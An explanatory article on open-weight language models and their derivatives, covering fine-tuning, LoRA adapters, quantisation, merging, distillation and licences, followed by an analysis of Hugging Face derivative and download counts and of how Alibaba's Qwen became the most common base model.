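# Open-weight AI models and their derivatives: how fine-tuning and customisation spread capabilities

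## What open weights are and how people build on them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI have all published such models, most of them language models, which take in and produce text. Other companies, universities and hobbyists then retrain, compress or combine them, and many publish the results on the Hugging Face Hub, the largest public site for sharing models. The new model is called a derivative model, and the one it was made from is its base model. Open-weight models are now widely used. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), eight of the ten models that processed the most text in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights. Mozilla estimated that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones.

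### Weights, source code and API access

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) by turning text into lists of numbers and multiplying those lists by large tables of other numbers, layer after layer. The numbers in the tables are the weights, or parameters. They start out random. During training, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The finished weights hold what the model has learned, although performance also depends on the model's architecture, its data and the training procedure, as the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, noted in a July 2024 report.

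A developer that opens its weights publishes these files, the code needed to run them and usually a model card, a short document on the model's uses and test results. Developers mostly keep the training data and training code private. According to the European OSAI Index, Meta described the training data of Llama 4, its April 2025 model family, only in general terms. Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with a full account of the data. There are exceptions, such as a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of its national model.

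Open-source AI requires more than open weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written one for AI. It lists four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To provide these freedoms, a developer must release the weights, the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". The developer need not release all the data. In its FAQ on *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the initiative argues that requiring this would leave open-source AI a tiny niche. The Decoder pointed out that many models their makers call open source, including Meta's Llama, fail to meet even this less strict definition.

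Every method described below for making derivatives works without the original training data. Keeping that data secret does, however, prevent others from checking what went into a model or rebuilding it from scratch.

The usual alternative to open weights is paid access through an API (application programming interface). The developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send inputs and receive outputs. Some developers also let API customers fine-tune a model, but the customised copy stays with the developer, who can log its use, turn customers away or switch it off. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on a private machine. NTIA considers this a benefit for hospitals and banks, whose data can stay on their own systems, and a drawback for anyone trying to detect misuse, because the developer can't see how the model is used.

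### Full fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, using either a smaller set of examples or rewards. The examples show good answers, and training adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. Training with rewards is called reinforcement learning. The model produces its own attempts, a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that scored well. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the derivative is a complete new set of files as large as the original.

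The main expense is memory. Training requires storing the weights, a gradient for each weight (the direction in which to move it) and running averages that the training algorithm keeps. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) puts the memory needed for a 65-billion-parameter model at more than 780 GB, or 12 bytes per parameter, of which the weight itself takes two. That fills ten of the 80 GB graphics processors (GPUs) common in data centres. *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 study by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times the hardware needed to run the model.

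Full fine-tuning can add real ability if the trainer has enough data. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) describes a Japanese derivative of Mistral 7B, a mostly English model from the French company Mistral. The derivative's makers trained it on a further 100 billion tokens of Japanese, which Akiba and colleagues estimate could take more than 10,000 GPU hours. Its average score on a set of Japanese tests rose from 55.7 to 66.1. This is close to a second round of the original training, and most fine-tuning involves far less training.

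Fine-tuning can also make a model lose abilities it already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. When Akiba and colleagues fully fine-tuned an English mathematics model on 1,069 Japanese maths problems, its score on other Japanese maths problems rose from 18.4 to 33.6, but its average on general Japanese tests fell from 60.1 to 43.4. The small, narrow training set probably made the loss worse.

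### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of added parameters that a trainer adjusts while the base model stays fixed. The commonest kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed at Microsoft. For a table of weights W, it produces

W' = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. (Most implementations also multiply BA by a constant.) Take a W of 4096 rows and 4096 columns, which holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B has 4096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4096 columns. Each contains 65,536 numbers, so the trainer adjusts 131,072 parameters instead of 16.8 million, about 0.8%. Their product BA is again a full 4096 by 4096 table and can alter every weight in W. What it lacks is freedom: each of its 4096 rows has to be a mixture of the same 16 rows. Hu and colleagues bet that the changes a model needs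 for a new task are simple enough to fit in that form. B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of its base.

For GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one customised version from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred such versions would take about 354 GB, including the base model, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies. A server can hold one base model and switch adapters for different customers. Alternatively, the trainer can compute W + BA once and publish the sum as an ordinary model, which runs exactly as fast as the base.

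The savings in arithmetic are smaller. Training still runs forward and backward through the whole base model, and skips only the step of updating W. Schulman and colleagues count 2N² + 6NR multiplications for LoRA against 3N² for full fine-tuning, where N is the width of the matrix and R is the rank. With the numbers above, LoRA needs 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning.

How well such a small addition can match full fine-tuning depends on how much the model has to learn. In experiments on Llama and Qwen models (Qwen is Alibaba's family), Thinking Machines found no gap on small and medium sets of examples, provided that the adapters covered all the layers. Once the data outgrew the adapter's capacity, LoRA learned less efficiently. In reinforcement learning, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. A 2026 course at the University of Virginia, *A Lesson Module for Graduate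 AI Agents Course*, teaches the rule of thumb that an adapter should have at least as many parameters as the training answers have tokens. A rank-16 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 44 million parameters, which is enough for most customisation but far too few for 100 billion tokens of Japanese.

Models trained with LoRA and with full fine-tuning can score equally and still differ internally. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the weight matrices that the two methods produce and found very different structure in them. The comparison by Akiba and colleagues also hints that the methods differ in how much of a model's existing ability they preserve. On the same 1,069 problems, a LoRA adapter raised the English mathematics model's score to 43.2, well above the score from full fine-tuning, and lowered its score on the general Japanese tests by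 4 points instead of 17.

### Quantisation

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model of 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB. At 4 bits, or half a byte, it takes 35 GB. The 16-bit version needs at least two 80 GB GPUs, while the 4-bit version fits on one (Singh, Pflueger and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack*).

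The simplest method is rounding. If the weights in one small block lie between −0.30 and 0.30, four bits give sixteen levels spaced 0.04 apart. A weight of 0.137 is closest to the twelfth level, so the computer stores that level's number and later reads it back as 0.14. It must also store the range of each block, which is why real files are somewhat larger than 35 GB. With blocks of 64 weights and a 32-bit constant for each block, the overhead is half a bit per weight, or about 4.4 GB for the 70-billion-parameter model. Dettmers and colleagues cut this to about 1.1 GB by quantising the constants as well. Better methods use a few hundred sample texts to choose the rounding so that errors partly cancel. None of these methods requires training or adds any ability to the model.

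Studies differ on how much ability quantisation removes. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death*, ran more than 500,000 evaluations of quantised Llama 3.1 models. At 8 bits, the loss was close to nothing in the best format. At 4 bits, on the harder of two sets of academic tests, the 8-billion-parameter model kept 96.1% of its score, the 70-billion model 97.4% and the 405-billion model 98.9%. Some later work reports larger losses. *Towards Green AI* (2026) reports that one 4-bit method often stayed within 2.5% or 5% of the original, while five others caused substantial drops on most tasks. On medical questions, *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found negligible losses at 8 bits and substantial ones at 4, varying with the model.

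Part of the disagreement may come from how carefully the models were compressed. Kurtić and colleagues chose their sample texts with care and found that poor ones made 4-bit models worse, while the clinical study used 128 passages from Wikipedia. Either way, a 4-bit download may be noticeably worse than the original model it is named after, and the loss is greatest in small models.

Quantisation and adapters can also be combined, which made customisation much more accessible to individuals. In QLoRA, the base model is held in memory at 4 bits while the trainer adjusts a 16-bit adapter on top. Dettmers and colleagues cut the memory needed to fine-tune the 65-billion-parameter model from over 780 GB to under 48 GB, and fine-tuned it on a single GPU in 24 hours. *AQLoRA* (2026) measured a peak of 19.1 GiB for an ordinary adapter on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and 10.0 GiB with a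 4-bit base (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB). Accuracy fell from 89.0 to 88.8 with the 4-bit base, which leaves half the memory of a 24 GB consumer card free. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters takes about 18 GB at 4 bits, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), though converting it from 16 bits briefly needs 80 GB of disk and ordinary memory.

### Merging

Merging combines the parameters of two or more models that share an architecture, with no further training. In the simplest version each weight of the new model is an average of the corresponding weights in its parents:

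θ_new = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

with λ between 0 and 1. A variant called task arithmetic subtracts the base model from each fine-tuned version, which leaves only the changes, and adds several sets of changes back to the base. Both normally require that the parents descend from the same base model. Two models trained separately may store similar knowledge in quite different places, and their average is then close to noise.

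Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, present merging as a way to combine specialised skills at minimal cost. The best-known demonstration comes from Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI, a Tokyo company. They merged three descendants of Mistral 7B, one fluent in Japanese and two good at mathematics in English, and tested the models on maths problems that required both a correct result and reasoning written in Japanese. The three parents scored 9.6, 18.4 and 30.0, while the merged model scored 52.0. Fine-tuning the parents on the same problems did not raise any of them above 43.2.

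That result came from an automatic search that tried 1,000 settings and scored each on 1,069 problems. With standard settings, merging the same three parent models produced a model that scored 35.2 with one method and 4.4 with another, and stacking layers from different parents produced a model that got nothing right.

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested merging with less carefully chosen parents. They took four Llama and Qwen base models, collected twelve public fine-tuned versions of each and merged random groups of them. Of the six methods tested, only task arithmetic, the oldest, reliably beat both the base model and the best parent, generally by less than 1% averaged over sixteen tests. The two findings are reasonably consistent. Merging helps when the parents have distinct skills that a task needs at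 the same time and someone is prepared to search for a good merge, but averaging whatever is popular on the Hub does little.

### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually larger. The student can learn to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, or it can train on text the teacher generated. The second method doesn't require the teacher's weights, so people can also use it to build on a closed model through its API, unless the model's owner notices and cuts off their account.

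Distillation requires paying to generate the teacher's answers and to fine-tune the student, which is often itself an open-weight model. DeepSeek used it to pass the reasoning skills of its R1 model to small Qwen and Llama models. Distillation can enable a student to solve a class of problems it couldn't solve before, although the teacher already had that ability. The resulting model derives from both the student and the teacher, but its files show only the student's origin. A distilled Qwen model, for example, has Qwen's architecture regardless of which teacher it learned from.

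### Licences

The right to do any of this comes from the licence that accompanies the weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that permissive licences, mainly Apache 2.0 and MIT, account for over 60% of the licences reported on the Hugging Face Hub. Apache 2.0 and MIT are ordinary software licences that let anyone use, change, sell and redistribute a model, provided they keep the copyright and licence notices. Apache 2.0 also explicitly grants patent rights and requires those who modify files to mark the changes.

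Other developers write their own terms. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires anyone who passes the model on to include an attribution notice, and requires users to follow an acceptable use policy. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release must ask Meta for a separate licence. The clause doesn't apply to a start-up that reaches 700 million users some years later. Llama 2's licence had the same clause, which Fortune (2023) read as a move to lock out rivals, and Meta kept it for Llama 3.2. According to an anonymous bilingual summary, *Llama 授權協議分析*, the terms also require developers to display "Built with Llama" and to begin the name of any derivative model with "Llama". Some developers' licences set the threshold by revenue instead of users.

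Conditions like these conflict with the Open Source Initiative's first freedom, which is to use a system for any purpose without asking permission. The missing data is a separate problem. The conditions are also hard to enforce, as NTIA observes of use restrictions in general. Laufer and colleagues traced licences from parent to derivative across 1.86 million models and found that terms drifted from restrictive to permissive, sometimes in conflict with the parent's licence. An uploader can easily label a Llama derivative as Apache-licensed. Meta's terms still apply, but the next person to download the model may never learn of them.

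### Why nobody can recall a release

Weights are files that anyone with a copy can run without contacting the developer. A developer can delete its own page and ask Hugging Face to remove copies, but it cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded or stop them from sharing those copies. In 2023, Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down. NTIA concludes that a developer cannot rescind access or moderate use once the weights are released. If a flaw or dangerous capability is discovered later, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

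Derivatives add to the difficulty because a full fine-tune, a merged model and a quantised copy each contain the base model in altered form, so they keep working even if every copy of the original disappears. An adapter would stop working, because its update, BA, has to be added to the original weights, W.

NTIA notes that large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can receive takedown requests. Quantisation makes takedowns harder because it lets people run models on their own machines.

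### Access, adaptation and new ability

Derivatives can spread access to an ability, adapt an ability to a new task, or create a new ability, and people often conflate the three. Access spreads when more people can use an ability that some model already had. Quantisation is the clearest example. The 4-bit model with 70 billion parameters is at best as good as the original, but a laboratory with one GPU can run it. Distillation also mostly spreads access, because the student model learns abilities the teacher already had and is cheaper to run.

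Most adapters direct a model's existing abilities to a particular language, subject or style. An experiment by Schulman and colleagues suggests how little such training may add. They used reinforcement learning to improve Llama 3.1 8B at mathematics, with about 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each. If each attempt yields one bit of information, right or wrong, the training conveyed at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. That is probably too little to teach a model mathematics, so the rewards more likely brought out abilities the base model had gained in its original training and made them more reliable. This estimate applies to one family of training methods, and learning from written examples can convey far more information.

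Whether an ability is new depends on what it is compared with. The merged Japanese mathematics model beat all its parents, and also Llama 2 70B, a model ten times its size, which scored 18.0 on the same problems. OpenAI's closed GPT-4 scored 78.8. The ability was therefore new among the open models in that comparison, but already available to anyone with an OpenAI account. NTIA uses a similar comparison to assess risk, considering what open weights add beyond closed models and existing technology such as search engines. By that measure, a derivative that only equals a paid service can still matter, because the company running the service can refuse a customer, while anyone who has downloaded the derivative can keep using it.

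## How derivative models are counted, and what the counts miss

Most published figures on the spread of open-weight models come from the Hugging Face Hub. At the end of November 2026, it held more than 3 million public models, over 170,000 of them derived from Alibaba's Qwen, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's autumn report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026). People cite such counts to argue about which companies and countries lead in open AI. The counts depend on two rough records, the download counter and the base-model tag.

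### Downloads

The Hub counts a download whenever a computer requests a model's files from its servers (Lambert and Brand, 2026, *The ATOM Report*). A person clicking a link and a script that fetches the same model every night both add to the count. Software companies run automatic tests whenever they change their code, and a test that needs a language model may download a tiny one each time. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Its tests keep downloading OPT-125M, a small model from 2022 that hardly anyone uses for anything else.

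Other practices make the count understate use. A company can download a large model once, copy it to a thousand servers and never contact the Hub again. Cloud providers keep their own copies for customers. The Hub's count also excludes downloads from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Lambert and Brand describe a 309-billion-parameter Xiaomi model, released in December 2025, that handled 27.2% of the traffic to leading open models on OpenRouter a month later without a comparable number of downloads.

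Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, had access to the Hub's internal download history from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 of the 1.88 million models then on the Hub accounted for 97.6% of all downloads, about 2.2 billion. The Hub's ordinary counter gives much larger numbers, recording 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026 for one small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns sentences into lists of numbers for search engines. That figure comes from 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese account of Hugging Face's summer report. The Hub had grown in the meantime, but repeated automatic requests probably explain much of the difference.

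Even after this cleaning, models from before 2023 had implausibly many downloads. For much of their analysis, Longpre and colleagues therefore counted a download only if it came within a year of the model's creation, reasoning that a better version usually appears within that time. The rule removes a lot of test traffic, but also any later downloads by real users who have stayed with an older model.

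### Base-model tags

People who upload a model can add a tag of the form "base_model:organisation/model" to record its parent. A longer form also gives the relationship, for example that the new model is a fine-tune. The Hub builds its lists of derivatives from these tags, so every count that relies on the tags leaves out untagged derivatives.

Nobody knows how many derivative models the counts miss. Longpre and colleagues found the Hub's metadata so patchy that they paid trained annotators $25 an hour to fill in details, including each model's origins. They could afford this only for the 2,875 models that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in any week of the period. These models accounted for half of all downloads, but for the other 99.7% of their sample, they had to rely mostly on what uploaders had written.

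Chains of derivatives can also obscure where a model's weights came from. Unsloth, a community account, publishes quantised and fine-tuning-ready copies of well-known models. In Hugging Face's summer count, which Constellation Research quotes, Unsloth was the third-largest source of derivatives after Qwen and Google. If someone fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model and tags that copy as the parent, the new model apparently counts towards Unsloth's total, although its weights came from Alibaba. Tags on distilled models also usually leave out the teacher model.

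### Family trees

Despite these gaps, researchers can use tags to trace descent over several generations. Laufer and colleagues linked each of their 1.86 million models to its declared parents and collected 1.25 million model cards. One of their smaller trees starts from IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 18 direct derivatives, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantised copies. Only two of the fine-tunes had derivatives of their own, but through them the tree grew to 147 models over five generations. The same pattern holds across the Hub, where people build on fine-tunes far more often than on adapters or quantised copies.

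The researchers then compared the licences recorded for parent and child models. Of the 320,065 pairs with a recorded licence, 14.98%, or about 48,000, had different licences. The changes tended towards permissive terms consistently enough that Laufer and colleagues could arrange the 20 most common licences in an order where 84% of changes moved from an earlier licence to a later one. Google's Gemma licence and several Llama licences were near the start. When a child of a Gemma-licensed model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, although Google's terms require anyone who passes on a derivative to include the original agreement.

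A parent's model card is also about twice as long as its child's on average, and about 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Base models often list many languages, while their fine-tunes tend to list one or a few, usually including English. This doesn't prove that the fine-tunes lost the other languages, because their makers may not have tested for them.

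The same caution applies to Laufer and colleagues' finding that two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. They measured similarity by comparing the words in the models' metadata, giving more weight to rare words. Random changes would be expected to produce the opposite pattern, so they concluded that fine-tuning pushes models in a common direction. But many people fine-tune models with the same few software packages, which write much of the metadata automatically. Two fine-tunes might therefore have similar metadata without sharing any change in behaviour, and the study did not test what the models could do.

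### Regional shares

Lambert and Brand use tags to find out whose models people build on. They track about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, leaving out image generators and models that only classify text or prepare it for search. They count a derivative if it is tagged with one of these models as its parent and has more than five downloads. They exclude copies in GGUF and MLX, two file formats for running models on personal computers, because so many people repackage small, popular models this way.

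By this measure, Chinese models' share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. The share of European models, mainly Mistral's, fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4%. Qwen, which had overtaken Meta's Llama as the usual base model, alone accounted for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026. The filters miss some spam, to which Lambert and Brand attribute most of a jump in Qwen's share in June 2024.

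A derivative's region is that of the company that made its base model. If a student in Nairobi trains an adapter on Qwen, the adapter counts as a derivative of a Chinese model. The 70% therefore measures how much people everywhere rely on Chinese base models, not where the people making derivatives live.

Downloads show a smaller Chinese lead, and its size depends on the method. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, and had 1.15 billion against 723 million by March 2026. According to Hugging Face's spring report (2026), as cited in daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, Chinese models had 41% of downloads between February 2025 and February 2026, and American models had 36.5%. Longpre and colleagues put China's share at 17.1% and the US share at 15.8% for models created in the year to August 2025.

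Much of this disagreement comes from how uploaders are categorised. Longpre and colleagues put uploaders with no known affiliation (33.8% of downloads) and international or online communities (23.8%) in two separate groups. Comparing only China and the US brings the results closer together. Chinese models had 1.08 downloads for every download of an American model in Longpre and colleagues' data, 1.12 in Hugging Face's and 1.59 in Lambert and Brand's. The last ratio is probably higher because Lambert and Brand leave out the small search and classification models, many of them American, that automated systems download constantly.

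Those two large groups also include many people who repackage other developers' work. In the same data, the community page of LM Studio, an app for running models on personal computers, had the most downloads of any account. Its share was 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek and 4.6% for Qwen. Someone who downloads LM Studio's copy of a Qwen model is using Alibaba's weights, but a simple count credits LM Studio. Longpre and colleagues also calculated some results crediting the base model's developer instead. They consider both methods valid because the first measures who distributes models and the second measures who makes them.

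### Alibaba's 300,000 derivatives

In August 2026 the Qwen team said developers had built more than 300,000 derivatives of its models (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*). Hugging Face counted 151,448 in its summer report, published on 14 August. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* pointed out this discrepancy and a similar one in downloads, which Alibaba put at over 3 billion and Hugging Face at 2.045 billion.

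The two download figures may be compatible. Hugging Face's number covers only 2026. Zhang applies the 3 billion to the previous six months, but *Alibabas Qwen wird zum weltweit meistheruntergeladenen offenen KI-Modell* (王, 2026) describes it as a cumulative total. Alibaba Cloud (2025) claimed more than 600 million downloads by November 2025. Adding Hugging Face's 2.045 billion gives about 2.65 billion. This sum excludes December 2025 and any downloads from other sites in 2026, so a cumulative total of 3 billion is quite plausible.

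The same explanation doesn't work for derivatives, because both figures are running totals. ModelScope could account for part of the gap, since the Hub's count excludes models hosted there. To account for the whole gap, ModelScope would need to host almost as many Qwen derivatives as the Hub, none of them copies of models already counted there. Untagged models and descendants credited to accounts such as Unsloth could account for some of the rest. Alibaba's claim, as these outlets reported it, didn't break the total down by site or type, so outsiders can't check these explanations.

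Alibaba's figure has also grown faster than the Hub's. The company claimed over 170,000 derivatives in November 2025 and added about 130,000 to that figure in less than nine months, or roughly 500 a day. Hugging Face counted 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, the Hub would have had about 100,000 in November 2025, and the gap between the two counts would have grown since then from about 70,000 to 149,000. Hugging Face's count reached 170,000 only in autumn 2026, about a year after Alibaba claimed that number.

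The figure of 151,448 derivatives is better for comparing Qwen with other model families, because Hugging Face used the same method to count 82,506 derivatives for Google and about 58,000 for Meta. It is almost certainly too low as an estimate of all Qwen derivatives.

### Adapters, fine-tunes and quantised copies

A total also combines very different kinds of derivatives. Hugging Face has published a table that breaks down the derivatives of each organisation's models by type. The table is undated and undocumented, but its Qwen total of 134,553 is lower than the summer report's. At 180 to 210 new derivatives a day, that gap would make the table about three months older than the report, from roughly late April or May 2026. The figures for Meta below combine its two entries, "meta" and "facebook".

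| Maker of the base model | Adapters | Fine-tunes | Quantised copies | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 94,320 | 28,908 | 9,564 | 1,761 | 134,553 |
| Google | 38,865 | 32,433 | 3,187 | 218 | 74,703 |
| Meta | 14,849 | 33,112 | 4,028 | 945 | 52,934 |
| Black Forest Labs | 37,779 | 812 | 211 | 21 | 38,823 |

Adapters make up 70% of Qwen's derivatives and account for most of its lead. Without them, Qwen would have about 40,000 derivatives, Meta 38,000 and Google 36,000. Meta and Google each have more fine-tunes than Qwen, but their totals cover hundreds of older models for tasks such as translation and image recognition. Many of these are small enough to fine-tune fully at little cost, so the totals don't show that developers prefer Llama or Gemma for serious work. The ranking depends heavily on counting an adapter as equal to a retrained model. Black Forest Labs,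 a German company that makes image generators, has nearly three-quarters as many derivatives as Meta, and 97% of them are adapters.

The table's column for merged models also shows zero for every organisation. That can't be right, since Laufer and colleagues found merges on the Hub, although far fewer than other kinds of derivative. The merges may be in the "other" column. Mistral's models, which were popular for merging, have 1,076 entries there. That is five times as many as Google's, even though Google has more than five times as many derivatives overall.

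The number of quantised copies is even harder to reconcile with other counts. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the summer report, gives 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen published only 54. Most GGUF files are quantised, so GGUF conversions should be roughly a subset of quantised copies, but there are three times as many GGUF conversions as quantised copies.

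Growth between the two counts can explain only part of the gap between 9,564 and 28,531. GGUF was spreading fast, and the number of repositories declaring it rose by 464% in the first seven months of 2026, while the number of model repositories rose by 21.5%. But the gap is 18,967, and Qwen's total grew by only 16,895 between the table and the summer report, so about 2,000 would remain unexplained even if every new derivative had been a GGUF conversion. The larger figure probably has a wider scope. It may include GGUF copies of other people's Qwen fine-tunes, or files that their uploaders tagged differently or not at all. If so, some of the 28,531 fall outside the 151,448, and dividing one by the other would not give the share of Qwen derivatives in GGUF format.

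### How few models people use

Most models on the Hub are rarely downloaded. 华尔街见闻 reports that the Hub had 2.96 million model repositories by the end of July 2026, and that 85.6% of them had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. About 44,000 repositories, or 1.5% of the total, received 99.2% of downloads. These figures cover all models, and the pattern could differ for derivatives alone, but a model family can add tens of thousands of derivatives that hardly anyone downloads.

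Likes don't predict downloads very well either. Only one model was among both the 25 most downloaded in 2026 and the 25 with the most likes. None of the 25 most downloaded was released in 2026, and thirteen came out in 2022.

Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters received 83% of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion received 1%. These shares cover only models whose size is known. Longpre and colleagues found that the Hub's size field was filled in for just 23.6% of models, and they had to estimate most of the others from file size. The 83% also includes search and classification models that automated systems download repeatedly. Among the language models that Lambert and Brand track, those with 7 to 9 billion parameters were the most popular, with about a third of downloads, and all models below 10 billion together received about three-quarters. People who want a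 model to write or answer questions thus tend to choose larger ones than you would expect from the 83% figure, though still small enough to fit on a single GPU.

Downloads can be concentrated in a few models even when they are spread across many companies. Longpre and colleagues found that Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022. Developers outside the top twenty have since increased their share from about 20% to more than half, even when downloads of derivatives are counted towards the base model's developer.

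### Derivatives and capability

A derivative count is reasonable evidence of which base models people find convenient to modify. It reflects the model's quality, its licence, the range of sizes on offer and the available software. Qwen steadily gains around 200 derivatives a day, with or without a major release, which suggests that many developers choose it by habit.

The number of derivatives is weak evidence that capability is spreading, because a style adapter trained in an afternoon and a model retrained on 100 billion tokens each add one to the total. The derivatives with the most users may also be those that change the base model least. For example, copies of Qwen models in GGUF format give more people access to Qwen without adding to its abilities. They had about 39.6 million downloads a month in summer 2026, nearly twice as many as Gemma's.

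The count leaves out derivatives that companies keep on their own servers, including American products built on Chinese models. Some of these probably matter more than thousands of public adapters. Research use is also hard to see in the count, because a researcher can run an open model without uploading anything. 凤凰网 reports from the autumn survey that papers using only open-weight models outnumbered those using only closed ones by three to one at the latest editions of three leading AI conferences.

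The number of uploads is also becoming a less reliable guide to the number of people involved, because an AI agent can train and upload many variants of a model in the time a person needs for one. In September 2026, software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on the Hub, counting datasets and apps as well as models.

The number of models in a field can be a poor guide to their ability, as in science. Between 1 January and 20 November 2026, developers published about 14,800 scientific models on the Hub, compared with 6,200 in the same period of 2025. Yet most of the open models tested on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, scored below 10%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, while OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Many of the new scientific models may be good at narrow tasks that this test doesn't cover, but confirming that would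 require testing them.

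## Alibaba's Qwen: how it became the most common base model

In January 2024, 1% of new derivatives of leading open language models were based on Qwen models. By February 2026, the share was 69%. Meta's Llama models had previously been the usual choice. The most likely explanation for the shift is that Alibaba, a Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, kept publishing new small models in many sizes, while Meta moved to much larger ones and then stopped updating them.

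### From Qwen to Qwen4

Alibaba published its first Qwen weights in August 2023, but few people outside China built on them. According to Lambert and Brand, the first two generations of Llama and the early Mistral models were the usual starting points for most of that year.

Lambert and Brand call the release of Qwen2.5 in September 2024 a pivotal moment, after which Qwen took a substantial share of derivatives from both Llama and Mistral. Qwen3 followed in April 2025. According to *Qwen3 Takes On DeepSeek-R1*, Alibaba released eight models at once, each with a reasoning mode that users could switch on or off. Two had a mixture-of-experts design, which runs only part of the model for each token. The larger had 235 billion parameters but used 22 billion at a time.

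Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February 2026, and its 35-billion-parameter model had 2.1 million downloads within two weeks. That was about twelve times as many as the tenth-ranked model of similar size had at the same age. In August, Alibaba released Qwen3.8, whose 27-billion-parameter version received more than 13,000 likes in its first month. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) reports that this was the fastest rise in popularity of any model on the Hub.

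The first Qwen4 model, Qwen4-Max, went on sale on 16 November 2026 without open weights. At the launch, 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reported that small and medium-sized Qwen4 models would follow as open releases. The first arrived on 4 December. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as having 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time, and an Apache 2.0 licence.

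Once quantised, the first open-weight Qwen4 model runs on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory, according to 自由時報's *阿里千問Qwen4首款開放權重模型登場！支援百萬Token、24GB顯卡也能跑* (2026). At 4 bits per parameter, 35 billion parameters take 17.5 GB, which fits. But the Hub lists the model at 57 billion parameters, which would take 28.5 GB, too much for the card. Most of the difference is probably a set of lookup tables that Alibaba added to the main model, which a computer could keep in its ordinary memory instead.

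### How Qwen overtook Llama

Llama itself trailed Mistral at first. Mistral's share of new derivatives peaked at 57% in December 2023, when Meta's was about half that. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and the more popular Llama 3.1 in July. Its share reached 44% that August but had fallen to 11% by February 2026.

The month Qwen took the lead is less clear. Lambert and Brand write that Qwen became the main choice as early as June 2024, but they attribute that month's jump mostly to spam and say Meta had its greatest lead in the second half of the year. Qwen's lasting lead therefore probably began some time after Qwen2.5 was released. From May 2025 onwards, at least 40% of new derivatives were based on Qwen.

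Downloads changed more slowly. Qwen passed Llama in September 2025, with 325.4 million cumulative downloads against 323.7 million. By March 2026, Qwen's total had nearly tripled to 942.1 million, while Llama's had risen to 476.0 million.

Some of this acceleration may come from a change in the data. Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from the download records up to July 2025, but used unfiltered records from August onwards. The change affects both families, but it may inflate Qwen's figures more, because automated systems download small models most heavily and Qwen has many of them. It can't account for the whole gap, though. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported that Hugging Face's own count for 2026, published in August, showed 2.045 billion downloads for Qwen, 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta.

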